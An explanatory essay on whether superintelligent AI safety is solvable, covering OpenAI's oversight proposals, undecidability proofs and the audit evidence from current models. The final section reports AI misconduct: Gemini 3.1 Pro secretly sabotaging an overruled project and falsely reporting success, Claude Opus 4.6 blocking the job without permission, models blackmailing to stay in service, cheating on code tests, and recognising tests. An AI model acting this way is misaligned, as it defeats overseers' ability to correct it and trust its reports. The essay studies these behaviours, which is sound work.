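# Whether the safety of superintelligent AI can be assumed solvable, and how far that justifies relying on government oversight

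## What is being assumed, and what oversight means

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, though OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and several of its rivals are working toward it. Many plans for living with such a system assume that researchers will find a way to make it safe before it exists, and that governments will ensure everyone who builds one uses that method. These assumptions support each other, because rules are easier to write once a safe method exists, and requiring the method by law makes it more valuable.

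As of December 2026, AI is not yet superintelligent, though in some areas it is already ahead of most experts. In November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 (ABC News, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week. But when Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

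### Alignment, technical safety and government oversight

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. Most of the difficulty is in the cases nobody checks. In one standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that rate well. This works only to the extent that the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so the alignment techniques of the time would not scale to superintelligence.

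People fear that if alignment fails, they will lose control of AI. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes AIs that resist correction or shut-down, misrepresent their motives or abilities, try to escape from the environment they run in, or seek unauthorised resources. He says an AI has "gone rogue" when it does such things and neither its user nor its designer intended it to. Power helps with almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals might all have reason to seek it. In a full loss of control, rogue AIs hold the power in the world, and people have been disempowered or killed. Carlsmith adds that many AIs with unrelated aims could bring this about without a single coordinated plot, and more easily if people had already put them in charge of companies, armies or a laboratory's security.

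Technical safety is a wider term than alignment, covering the methods that make a system safe to build and run: alignment, monitoring, and the testing of both. A developer whose system is imperfectly aligned but very well monitored might still run it safely, at least for some uses.

Government oversight means public rules, inspection, licensing and the power to order changes or a stop. AI researchers also use the term "scalable oversight" for something unrelated to governments, which Leike explained in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* as a set of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. Standards that companies write for themselves are not government oversight either. In 2026, OpenAI undertook to build voluntary standards with other developers, "with or without government support". Such standards might be useful, but no public body could enforce them.

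### How the two assumptions came together

The best-known early statement of both ideas is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023. The company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and Sutskever, then its chief scientist, thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, and they named three things the world would need.

Altman and his co-authors called for coordination among the leading developers. Major governments might set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers might agree to limit how fast capability at the frontier grows each year. They also proposed an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. It would have authority over any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power, and it could inspect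 systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, limit deployment, and set security requirements. Companies could start by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Altman and his co-authors wanted no licences or audits of this kind below the threshold. Finally, they listed the technical capability to make a superintelligence safe, which they called "an open research question".

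They also considered not building superintelligent AI, but judged that stopping would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and concluded that "we have to get it right". They argued that the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, and the number of builders is growing fast. In their view, a halt would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work.

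If stopping is very hard, a technical solution would be extremely valuable, but it does not follow that one exists. Altman and his co-authors did not claim that it does, and they were honest in calling this an "open research question", but their plan would be of little use if there is no solution. The inspectorate could restrict deployment and the developers could cap their rate of growth, and both would allow more time for research. But testing for compliance with safety standards works only if meeting those standards makes a superintelligence safe, and only the unfinished research could produce such standards.

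Six weeks later OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Leike, with the goal of solving the core technical challenges within four years, mainly by building an AI that would do the research. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to then. Leike told Filan the target was mid-2027, and in the same conversation called alignment "a wide open research problem".

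OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. Both leaders had already resigned, and the roughly 25 remaining members were reassigned. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. They said that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more chips. Nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or some other schedule. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Leike complained publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". The episode bears on whether a company under commercial pressure will keep to a research timetable. It is not evidence that alignment is insoluble, because the team seems never to have had the computing power it was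 promised.

Mid-2027 is now about seven months away, and OpenAI's leaders still treat the question as open. In OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the company held that a developer must be able to "robustly align and control" a superintelligent system before releasing it, and that getting there will take further technical work. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, call alignment "itself a hard research problem" and expect to need AI's help with it. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's present chief scientist.)

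OpenAI has been less consistent about the government's part in the plan. In that 2025 statement it wanted minimal new burdens on AI at around its then-current level, and doubted that "typical regulation" could do much if superintelligence came at unprecedented speed. It preferred to work closely with the executive branches of several countries. When the company published a set of policy ideas in April 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting were good. He also pointed out that OpenAI executives were leading lobbying through a political committee that favours industry-friendly rules. By June, Altman and Pachocki were again asking for an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development when needed.

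On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They now want developers to agree on limits to how far a superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. In 2023 they had dismissed stopping as impractical, but they now say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes a reason they give, which is that even if alignment succeeds perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." If that is right, solving alignment would not by itself give the 2023 plan the solution it needed. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much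 smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that did not.

### Four things "solvable" can mean

Someone who calls the safety problem solvable may be making any of these claims:

- A method exists in principle. Some way of building and running a superintelligent system would make it safe, whether or not anyone ever hits on it.
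- People can find such a method, with whatever help they can get from machines they have reason to trust.
- They will find it in time, that is, before anyone builds a superintelligent system.
- Outsiders can confirm that it works. A regulator or a rival company could tell a working method from one that merely looks as if it works.

Assuming that researchers will find a method in time means assuming that a method exists and that they can find it. But a method could exist and be findable without being found in time. Confirming that a method works is a separate problem, because a company might have a good method and no way to prove it to anyone else. In a footnote to their announcement, Leike and Sutskever say that solving the problem includes giving "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community".

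Suppose an engineer at an AI company accepts only that a method for making superintelligent AI safe exists in principle. A trained model is a very long list of numbers. She sees no reason why every list that yields a superintelligent system should yield a treacherous one, so she thinks at least one possible list is safe. But the only way she knows to choose a list is to train a model on behaviour that people can score, and a faithful system would score the same as one that behaves well only while someone is watching. She doubts that anyone will think of a better way, and if someone did, she would expect it to take decades, whereas her employer hopes to finish in a few years. An inspector using the same tests could not tell the two systems apart either. She can sincerely say that alignment is solvable and also believe that her company is about to build something nobody can make safe.

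Her view is coherent, though it may be too gloomy, and even the part she accepts is open to dispute. A theorem can be provable for a century or more before anyone finds a proof. Mathematicians can wait because nothing terrible happens in the meantime, but the builders of a superintelligence may not be able to.

There is already a small sign that confirming an AI is safe could be difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities of AI models that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Abilities should be easier to assess than safety, because a model shows its abilities by using them, while outsiders have to infer whether it would behave the same way unobserved.

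### Solving, handling and avoiding the problem

Carlsmith's essay identifies ways to avoid failing on alignment without solving the problem. He starts from two goals, which he calls Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, and failing on alignment means failing at this goal. Benefits means gaining access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases, whether or not anyone then chooses to do them.

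To *solve* the problem, in his sense, people must achieve both goals, build superintelligent agents, and become able to use the agents' main useful abilities safely. To *handle* it, people must build such agents and stay safe, but without becoming able to use most of those abilities safely. They might trust the agents only with mathematics, for example, or run them only under extremely tight restrictions, and would have to use other means for everything else. To *avoid* it, people must not build superintelligent agents at all, which is the world's current position.

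Handling or avoiding the problem need not mean giving up the benefits of superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks that narrower systems, or fast ones only somewhat better than people, might deliver many of the same benefits, though perhaps more slowly or at greater cost. If they do, he counts the outcome as a full "victory". If people stay safe but miss the main benefits, he calls it "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary. In 2023 Altman and his co-authors wrote as if solving the problem were the only acceptable outcome. Their 2026 proposal leaves room for avoiding it, since it includes limits and allows for never building superintelligence.

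Carlsmith's standard for "solved" is also deliberately modest. It does not require that people can safely build still more powerful systems, that a careful developer can keep pace with a reckless one, or that the safety lasts. One company might solve the problem in his sense while a rogue AI from another laboratory is already loose, or while the company has too little power to restrain competitors who take no precautions. A solution in one laboratory therefore does not guarantee that others will use it, and the second assumption, about governments, is supposed to fill that gap.

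Some people reject the word "solve" altogether. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares alignment to parenting, marriage and diplomacy, which people maintain by constant adjustment and never finish. One reader replied that a system competent at making those adjustments would itself be the solution. The essay's objection applies to anyone who expects a single discovery to solve alignment permanently, but much less to Carlsmith, who does not require a permanent solution. If the objection is even partly right, though, a regulator would have to keep checking a system after approving it.

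The essay also raises the question of whose intentions an aligned system should follow: its user's, the shareholders', the majority's or the developer's. A system that faithfully follows a bad instruction is aligned in the sense defined above. So governments would still have work to do after complete technical success, but it would be a far more ordinary task than policing the construction of machines that nobody knows how to make safe. Which task they would face depends on what people are entitled to assume about the technical problem. If people can defend only the claim that a safe method exists in principle, an inspector has no method to enforce. If researchers have a safe method in time but outsiders cannot confirm that it works, the inspector has to take the developer's word for it. What does each of the four claims justify leaving to government?

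## Mathematical arguments that no one can guarantee a superintelligence is safe

Some computer scientists argue on mathematical grounds that nobody could ever guarantee that a superintelligence is safe. They build on a result about computer programs that Alan Turing published in 1936. If they are right, inspectors will never have a complete test for safety, and governments should not plan on getting one.

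### The checker that cannot exist

Some programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to work out, from a program's text and its input, which of the two will happen. Turing proved that no program can get this right in every case. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own text, then loops for ever if the prediction is "finishes" and stops if the prediction is "runs for ever". The predictor would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave.

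*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, which was published in a journal in 2021, shows that no checker can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would ever harm anyone. Suppose such a checker existed. Take any program Q, and write a new program that simulates Q in isolation and then does something harmful if Q finishes. The simulation cannot hurt anyone, so the new program does harm exactly when Q finishes. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether Q halts, without anyone having to run the new program. This works for every Q, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

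Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalizes this result to every property of what programs do, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can correctly decide, for all programs, whether they have such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under a hundred lines long, which anyone can check. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives examples that the theorem does cover, such as whether a program ever outputs the letter X, or whether an agent ever acts outside its permitted set of actions. The theorem also covers alignment, because alignment is a property of what a program does.

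There is also no algorithm that can decide, for every program, whether it is superintelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, but the theorem does not support that inference. By the same reasoning, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it plays good chess, yet people who lose to a chess program can usually tell that it plays well.

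### Applying the theorem to superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy would stop it whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it run otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate any other program, that it takes the state of the world as its input, and that it can take at least one harmful action. Containing it would then require a checker that can tell whether any given program will cause harm, which is impossible.

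They acknowledge that engineers can prove things about particular programs, a practice called formal verification, and mention its use in train scheduling. They think it cannot help here because a superintelligence would run on a general-purpose programming language, with powerful sensors and the whole world as input. People who wanted its help with epidemics or poverty could not restrict it any further. The objection about the language is weak, since engineers have verified particular programs written in general-purpose languages. But any design for a provably safe system has to answer the much stronger objection that the system would take the whole world as input.

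One example used to support these arguments now counts against them. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program is one. As of 2016, no one had been able to prove whether about 40 tiny programs, each with only five internal states, ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of them with a computer-checked proof, using methods that worked for these particular programs even though no general method exists. A superintelligence, however, would be enormously larger than a five-state program.

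Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes the argument further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He complains that safety research assumes the control problem is solvable, although he could find no proof of this, or even a rigorous argument for it. The complaint is fair, but his conclusion that the problem is unsolvable relies on two choices. First, he considers only the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly rewrites itself, while granting that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. Second, he holds that where human survival is at stake, there is "no such thing as partial safety", so a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe and an even chance of it both count as failure. Carlsmith's standard for solving alignment is far less demanding.

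Part of Yampolskiy's case is a non-mathematical example in which a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that follows orders literally halts in the middle of the motorway, while one that infers what the passenger meant pulls in at the next rest stop. A car that acts on its own judgement of what is good for the passenger drives to the gym without being told to, because the passenger would benefit from exercise. The more the car relies on its own judgement, the less harm a foolish order can do, but the less control the passenger has. Yampolskiy concludes that people can have control or safety but not both. The example does show a trade-off, but most people would accept the car that pulls in at the rest stop.

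In his best-known argument, Yampolskiy likens controlling a superintelligence to building "a perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, 2024). Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises behind such claims. In their reconstruction, Yampolskiy equates permanent safety with writing the most complex software ever made, with no bugs, and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. Meanwhile, the system would be learning, changing its own code and perhaps storing parts of it elsewhere, and people would get no second chance. The researchers add a premise he left unstated, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

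Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break the laws of thermodynamics, but no comparable law makes software go wrong. Yampolskiy can cite software's track record and a forecast. Both deserve weight, but neither is a proof, and most bugs are not catastrophic.

His worry about self-modification is harder to dismiss. An online essay, *Designing for perpetual control*, quotes him as objecting to the idea of a device that "will always guarantee that the new iteration is just as safe". If every rewrite carried the same small risk of losing that safety, disaster would eventually become almost certain. But the total risk can stay small if the risk of each rewrite falls fast enough. For example, if the first rewrite carries a risk of one in a thousand and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds two in a thousand, however many rewrites there are.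 Whether later generations would be that much better at checking their successors is an empirical question, which theorems about halting don't answer.

### The impossibility papers of 2025 and 2026

The halting argument is about whether a safety checker can exist at all, while *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) is about how long one would take. Yao claims that verifying safety is "coNP-complete". A yes-or-no question belongs to the class coNP if a "no" answer always has a short proof. "Is this system safe on every input?" qualifies, because a single unsafe input proves that the answer is no. The coNP-complete questions are the hardest in the class. In the worst cases, every known method for answering them takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists.

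Yao's proof starts from a logical formula with *m* true-or-false variables and constructs a system that takes values for those variables as input. The system behaves safely when the values make the formula true and unsafely otherwise, so it is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true. Deciding whether a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem.

The theorem is correct, but it does not support Yao's conclusion. The proof applies only if the inspector requires an error rate below 1 in 2^*m*, where *m* is the number of true-or-false inputs to the system. Yao expects society to demand something like one error in a billion, and claims that checking any sufficiently complex system to that standard is intractable. But 2^30 is about a billion, so the proof covers that standard only for systems with fewer than 30 inputs, and a computer can check those by trying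 every combination of inputs. For larger systems, the proof covers only stricter standards. The theorem also concerns the worst case among all systems, whereas a designer can choose one that is easy to check.

Yao's better argument for caring about the worst case is that a capable and misaligned system would search for the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to distrust a low average failure rate, and it doesn't depend on any result about coNP.

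The same paper also claims that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible ones, so that a random choice of a network's parameters would have no chance of producing one. The proof contradicts itself. Yao states that a network's margin of safety changes continuously as its parameters change. A network with margin to spare must then stay safe under small enough changes, so it is surrounded by a region of safe networks with positive volume. Yao's step to the contrary works only for a network exactly on the threshold. When Yao sampled 50,000 simple systems at random, 0.372% of them, or about 186, met the chosen hazard limit. Yao offers this result as support for the claim, but it shows that safe systems are rare, at least among untrained ones, not that they have measure zero.

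A few months later Yao offered a different proof in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), which concerns families of networks that can, if large enough, approximate any continuous function as closely as required. Yao argues that useful networks of this kind are necessarily dense with "catastrophes". In the most common type of network, these are the boundaries between regions in which the network computes a straight-line function. The output changes slope at such a boundary but does not jump. Income tax changes in the same way at the edge of every tax band, so a "catastrophe" in this sense need not be harmful.

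Yao also wrongly infers what a particular trained network does compute from what a family of networks could compute. The paper does cite one relevant fact, which is that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an input often make present networks give a completely different answer. Regulators should take this evidence of fragility seriously, but it does not show that every useful network must be dangerous.

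Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, claim to prove from undecidability that misalignment is inevitable. Undecidability alone does not show this, because even if no algorithm can sort all programs into aligned and misaligned, a particular program may still be aligned. As a remedy, they propose a mixed population of AI agents with different aims, none of which can dominate. They ran ten ethical debates in each of two set-ups, one with proprietary language models and one with openly available ones, and found that the open models shifted their stated opinions more when provocateurs joined in. Shifts in chatbots' stated opinions on questions such as euthanasia do not show whether such a mixture would restrain a superintelligence.

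Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, is more careful. He argues that no checker for general AI systems can have all of these qualities at once:

- *Soundness*: it never certifies an unsafe system.
- *Completeness*: it certifies every safe one.
- *Tractability*: it finishes in a reasonable time.

He relies on Rice's theorem for systems with unlimited inputs. Real computers are finite, and he grants that exhaustive search could in principle decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but the search may be impractically long. For example, exhaustive search could in principle find the perfect answer for every chess position, but there are roughly 10^44 of them, too many for any computer to work through. There is also no algorithm that can certify in general that a property holds across every possible finite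 hardware configuration.

Gumbau Mezquita then applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. Whether a program stays safe after its next rewrite is a property of what it does, so no general algorithm can tell in advance which safe systems will remain safe. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can receive a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general. This last claim depends largely on how he defines "general". A model with frozen parameters that outperformed the best experts at nearly all intellectual work would count as narrow on his definition, but hardly anyone else would call it narrow. Freezing the parameters would also not fully solve the problem, because a frozen model that keeps notes and writes new programs for itself can still change what it does. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his result does not mean self-modifying systems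 are unsafe.

### What the proofs leave open

All the undecidability proofs concern a checker that must give a correct yes or no for every program, so they don't rule out one that may also answer "unknown". As *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explains, any algorithm for the halting problem will err or give no definite answer on infinitely many cases, but it can still be right about others. For example, a checker could confirm that a program halts if its text contains no loops and no instruction to call itself or any other program, and answer "unknown" about everything else. It would be fast and never wrong, but it would fail to clear many programs that do halt. In Gumbau Mezquita's terms, it gives up completeness, and for safety that is the best of the three qualities to lose.

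The proofs also depend on unusual programs, such as one that contains the checker and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Developers don't have to build such programs. They could instead design a system together with a proof of its safety, and an inspector would only need to check the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A few hundred lines of code can check a proof, and people need to understand only those lines, not the proof or the system.

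This also answers Gumbau Mezquita's argument that only another general AI could audit a general AI, so every auditor would need its own auditor, without end. If the first system has to supply its own proof, a small, simple program can check that proof and serve as the final auditor. The same rule could govern self-modification, with a system adopting a rewrite only when a proof shows that the new version meets the old specification. The system would have to forgo every improvement it could not prove safe, which might be a very large sacrifice.

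None of this makes the systems that companies build easier to verify. Developers do not derive them from a specification, and test scores do not prove that a system is safe. But the theorems limit only what can be guaranteed, and a trained system could be safe even if nobody could ever show it. The mathematics therefore weakens the claim that outsiders can confirm a system is safe, but not the claim that a safe method exists in principle.

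### Designs that come with a proof

Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability result and conclude that developers should build systems out of parts with known properties, and in particular build systems that are certain to halt. A single pass through an ordinary neural network is already certain to halt, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If the network's input is *L* bits long, an inspector could in theory try all 2^*L* inputs. For a message of a hundred characters, at eight bits each, the number of possible inputs has 241 digits.

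Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering each output through a "judge" program. If the judge disapproves, the system gives a harmless default answer instead, so the combined system is certain to satisfy the judge. This guarantee can fail for an AI agent that calls its model repeatedly, deciding each time whether to continue, because the agent may never stop. A counter that shuts the agent down after a fixed number of steps would ensure that it stops. Melo and colleagues also consider building a growing penalty for elapsed time into the system's goals, but that works only if the system pursues the goals its designers wrote down, which is a large part of what needs verifying.

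They admit that halting makes alignment decidable but does not solve it. A system can do a lot of damage before it halts, and it might start another system that never does. The filter is also only as reliable as its judge, and nobody knows how to write a judge that recognises every harmful output, especially when the harm comes from a series of steps that each look harmless.

Dalrymple and colleagues address this difficulty. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a mathematical model of how its actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the model is right, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it does not. Finding the proofs may be the easiest part. They hope that AI can do much of this work while interacting only with a program that checks proofs.

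The specification is harder to write. Engineers routinely specify that a robot must not hit anything, but Dalrymple and colleagues ask what it would mean to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who takes it. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Measurable stand-ins for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail when a powerful system optimises for them.

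The model of the world is harder still, because it often has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting what a person will do, and the proof would have to hold for the whole range. This is a good way to avoid a false guarantee, but if the range includes everything people might do with a chemistry lesson, the only provably safe system may be one that refuses to teach chemistry. The risk of error in the model also grows with the number of steps the proof covers. If the model has up to a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering a million steps guarantees only about a 37% chance of safety.

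They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans must itself predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. But a model good enough for a hostile planner to find one route that works may not be good enough for a guarantee, which has to cover every route. Neither proposal yet offers a proof that anyone could rely on for a general system acting in the open world.

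### What a regulator can ask for

Proofs are more promising for simple devices around the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or have a remote off switch. A regulator could require such devices without understanding the AI, and they would limit what a superintelligence could reach. Attackers could still defeat them, since formally verified systems have been broken into by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

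No regulator can have a test that correctly judges whether any given AI system is safe. It can still put the burden of showing safety on the developer, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend above some threshold of risk or capability. The developer would have to state what the system will not do, list the assumptions behind that statement, and supply evidence. Without a proof, the evidence would be tests, with their statistical limits, along with monitoring records and argument. The regulator would refuse approval if it could not tell whether the system was safe. This rule would sometimes keep a safe and useful system off the market, and its developer would have a legitimate complaint.

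An approval would cover only the version the regulator had examined, so a system that rewrote itself would need a new approval. Approval would not restrain other people either. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that someone could take a program with proven safeguards, remove them, and distribute copies too widely to recall. A proof about the original program would not stop the copies, so someone with the power to find them and shut them down would have to do it.

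## What present AI models show about how hard alignment is

A developer who cannot prove that a system is safe has to offer test results and the system's record in use as evidence. In January 2026 Jan Leike argued in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", that the test results had become encouraging. Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team until 2024 and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which their models broke into or misused other people's computer systems, and at least one of those models had done well on the kind of test Leike relies on.

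### How one model audits another

Leike had been nervous early in 2025. Developers were making models more capable through large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Some researchers feared that this would produce systems that had their own goals and tended to hide them. Among the first models trained this way, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on the tests meant to check its code, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. In staged scenarios, most of these models would blackmail people to stay in service.

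He changed his mind largely because of automated auditing, which he considers the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one. An audit starts from a short description of a situation, such as a model that faces shutdown unless it harms someone. An auditing model simulates the situation by writing the user's messages and inventing the files, emails and program outputs that the tested model, or target, will see. The target decides what to do at each step, while the auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour. A third model, the judge, then reads the whole transcript and scores or categorises it.

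In one audit from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the main research agent on a fictional project to remove certain concepts from an AI model. In the story, Gemini had objected that the change would leave the model unable to say that it withdrew its consent, and the project's leader had overruled the objection. In one run, Gemini secretly made the change ineffective and reported success. It admitted this only when the leader asked direct questions.

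Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. The judge found secret sabotage in 11 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, in one run of the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, and in none of the 200 runs of the other ten models. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the job without permission in 13 of its 20 runs, but told the team each time.

A score of zero in such a test is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model misbehaves in none of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval that Lynch and colleagues use still allows a true rate of up to about 16% in that scenario. They also refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and warn that other models might fail in a version nobody tried.

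### The improvement of 2025

In Anthropic's audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the two Claude models released that May. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over the same period, and Leike considers OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as well aligned as Opus 4.5. Fixed tests and users' impressions also suggested that alignment had improved.

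Leike was most struck by how little it took to stop blackmail and similar behaviour. His colleagues added some example conversations, some training tasks, and some artificial data for the system that assigns rewards. He reports that from Sonnet 4.5 onward, the rate of such behaviour in tests was "essentially 0". If reinforcement learning had been producing stubborn hidden goals, a few additions to the training data would probably not have changed the results so much, unless the models had merely learned to hide the goals better.

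A model might also have learned to recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This could make a good score worthless, since the model might behave well only in tests. Leike's colleagues tried to estimate the effect with "white-box" methods, which examine a network's internal activity as well as its output. Researchers can, for instance, weaken the internal signal that accompanies recognising a test and see whether behaviour gets worse. Leike's colleagues also found that one set of training data was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and removed it. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. If its good scores had depended on spotting tests, they should have fallen when it spotted fewer of them. Leike concludes that awareness had some effect, but a small one compared with the real progress. He does not extend that conclusion to other companies'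 models.

This is good evidence about Opus 4.5, but the near-zero rate of blackmail may partly reflect models recognising that they were being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, which describes that model's abilities and test results, omits the full results for scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it was in a test, as Sonnet 4.5 had before it, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency. Leike dates the drop to zero from Sonnet 4.5, so that first zero is weak evidence, though the low scores of later models may reflect how they would really behave.

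Awareness of being tested has since become more common. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported better results than for Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, but also significantly more written remarks about being in a test. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, also from June, Anthropic wrote that this awareness is "not always verbalized", so counting the remarks will miss some of it. The evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at length, according to Forkast. Leike's estimate that awareness plays a minor part was for a model released in November 2025 and may not hold for these newer models.

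### Human writing and repeated correction

Alignment might be easier than people once expected because today's models start by learning to predict vast amounts of human writing. In 2019, when leading researchers debated whether anyone could teach human values to an AI, the most impressive systems learned by trial and error in artificial environments. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, which could not have taught it what people care about. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that a model trained on human writing "understands human values fairly innately now". A developer can then train it on written principles, as Anthropic does with its constitution for Claude, because the model has already learned how people use words like "harmless".

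The same writing contains plenty of bad examples. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced Claude's blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive. Anthropic also says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, so the cause may matter less than whether developers can train the behaviour away. A model can also understand a value and still act against it, which is a deeper difficulty. When Mythos 5 did something reckless for a user, Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that it was crossing a line.

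Optimists also argue that developers do not have to succeed on the first attempt, because they release a succession of models, each somewhat better than the last, and can correct each model's faults in the next. Garriga-Alonso thinks that no new model will suddenly outclass all the others, because training one is expensive, models improve slowly while they train, and progress so far has been very smooth. On this view, developers can fail many times and learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist, still fears there will not be time for enough attempts.

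Some researchers have changed their careers or forecasts in response to these arguments. Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Transformer reports that he found current models better aligned than he had expected and is hopeful about using weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones.

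When people who have studied a danger for years decide that it is smaller than they thought, that is some evidence that it is. But Dalrymple's figures are a personal judgement, and even a 5% chance of human extinction would be among the largest risks anyone faces. Both men also changed their minds before the incidents of summer 2026.

Other assessments from early 2026 were already more guarded. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay from March, agrees that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but argues that they aren't improving enough to match the higher stakes. In April, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best aligned model so far by a significant margin. *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card, records that Anthropic also thought it probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of its models so far. A more capable model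 can do more damage when it misbehaves, even if it misbehaves less often.

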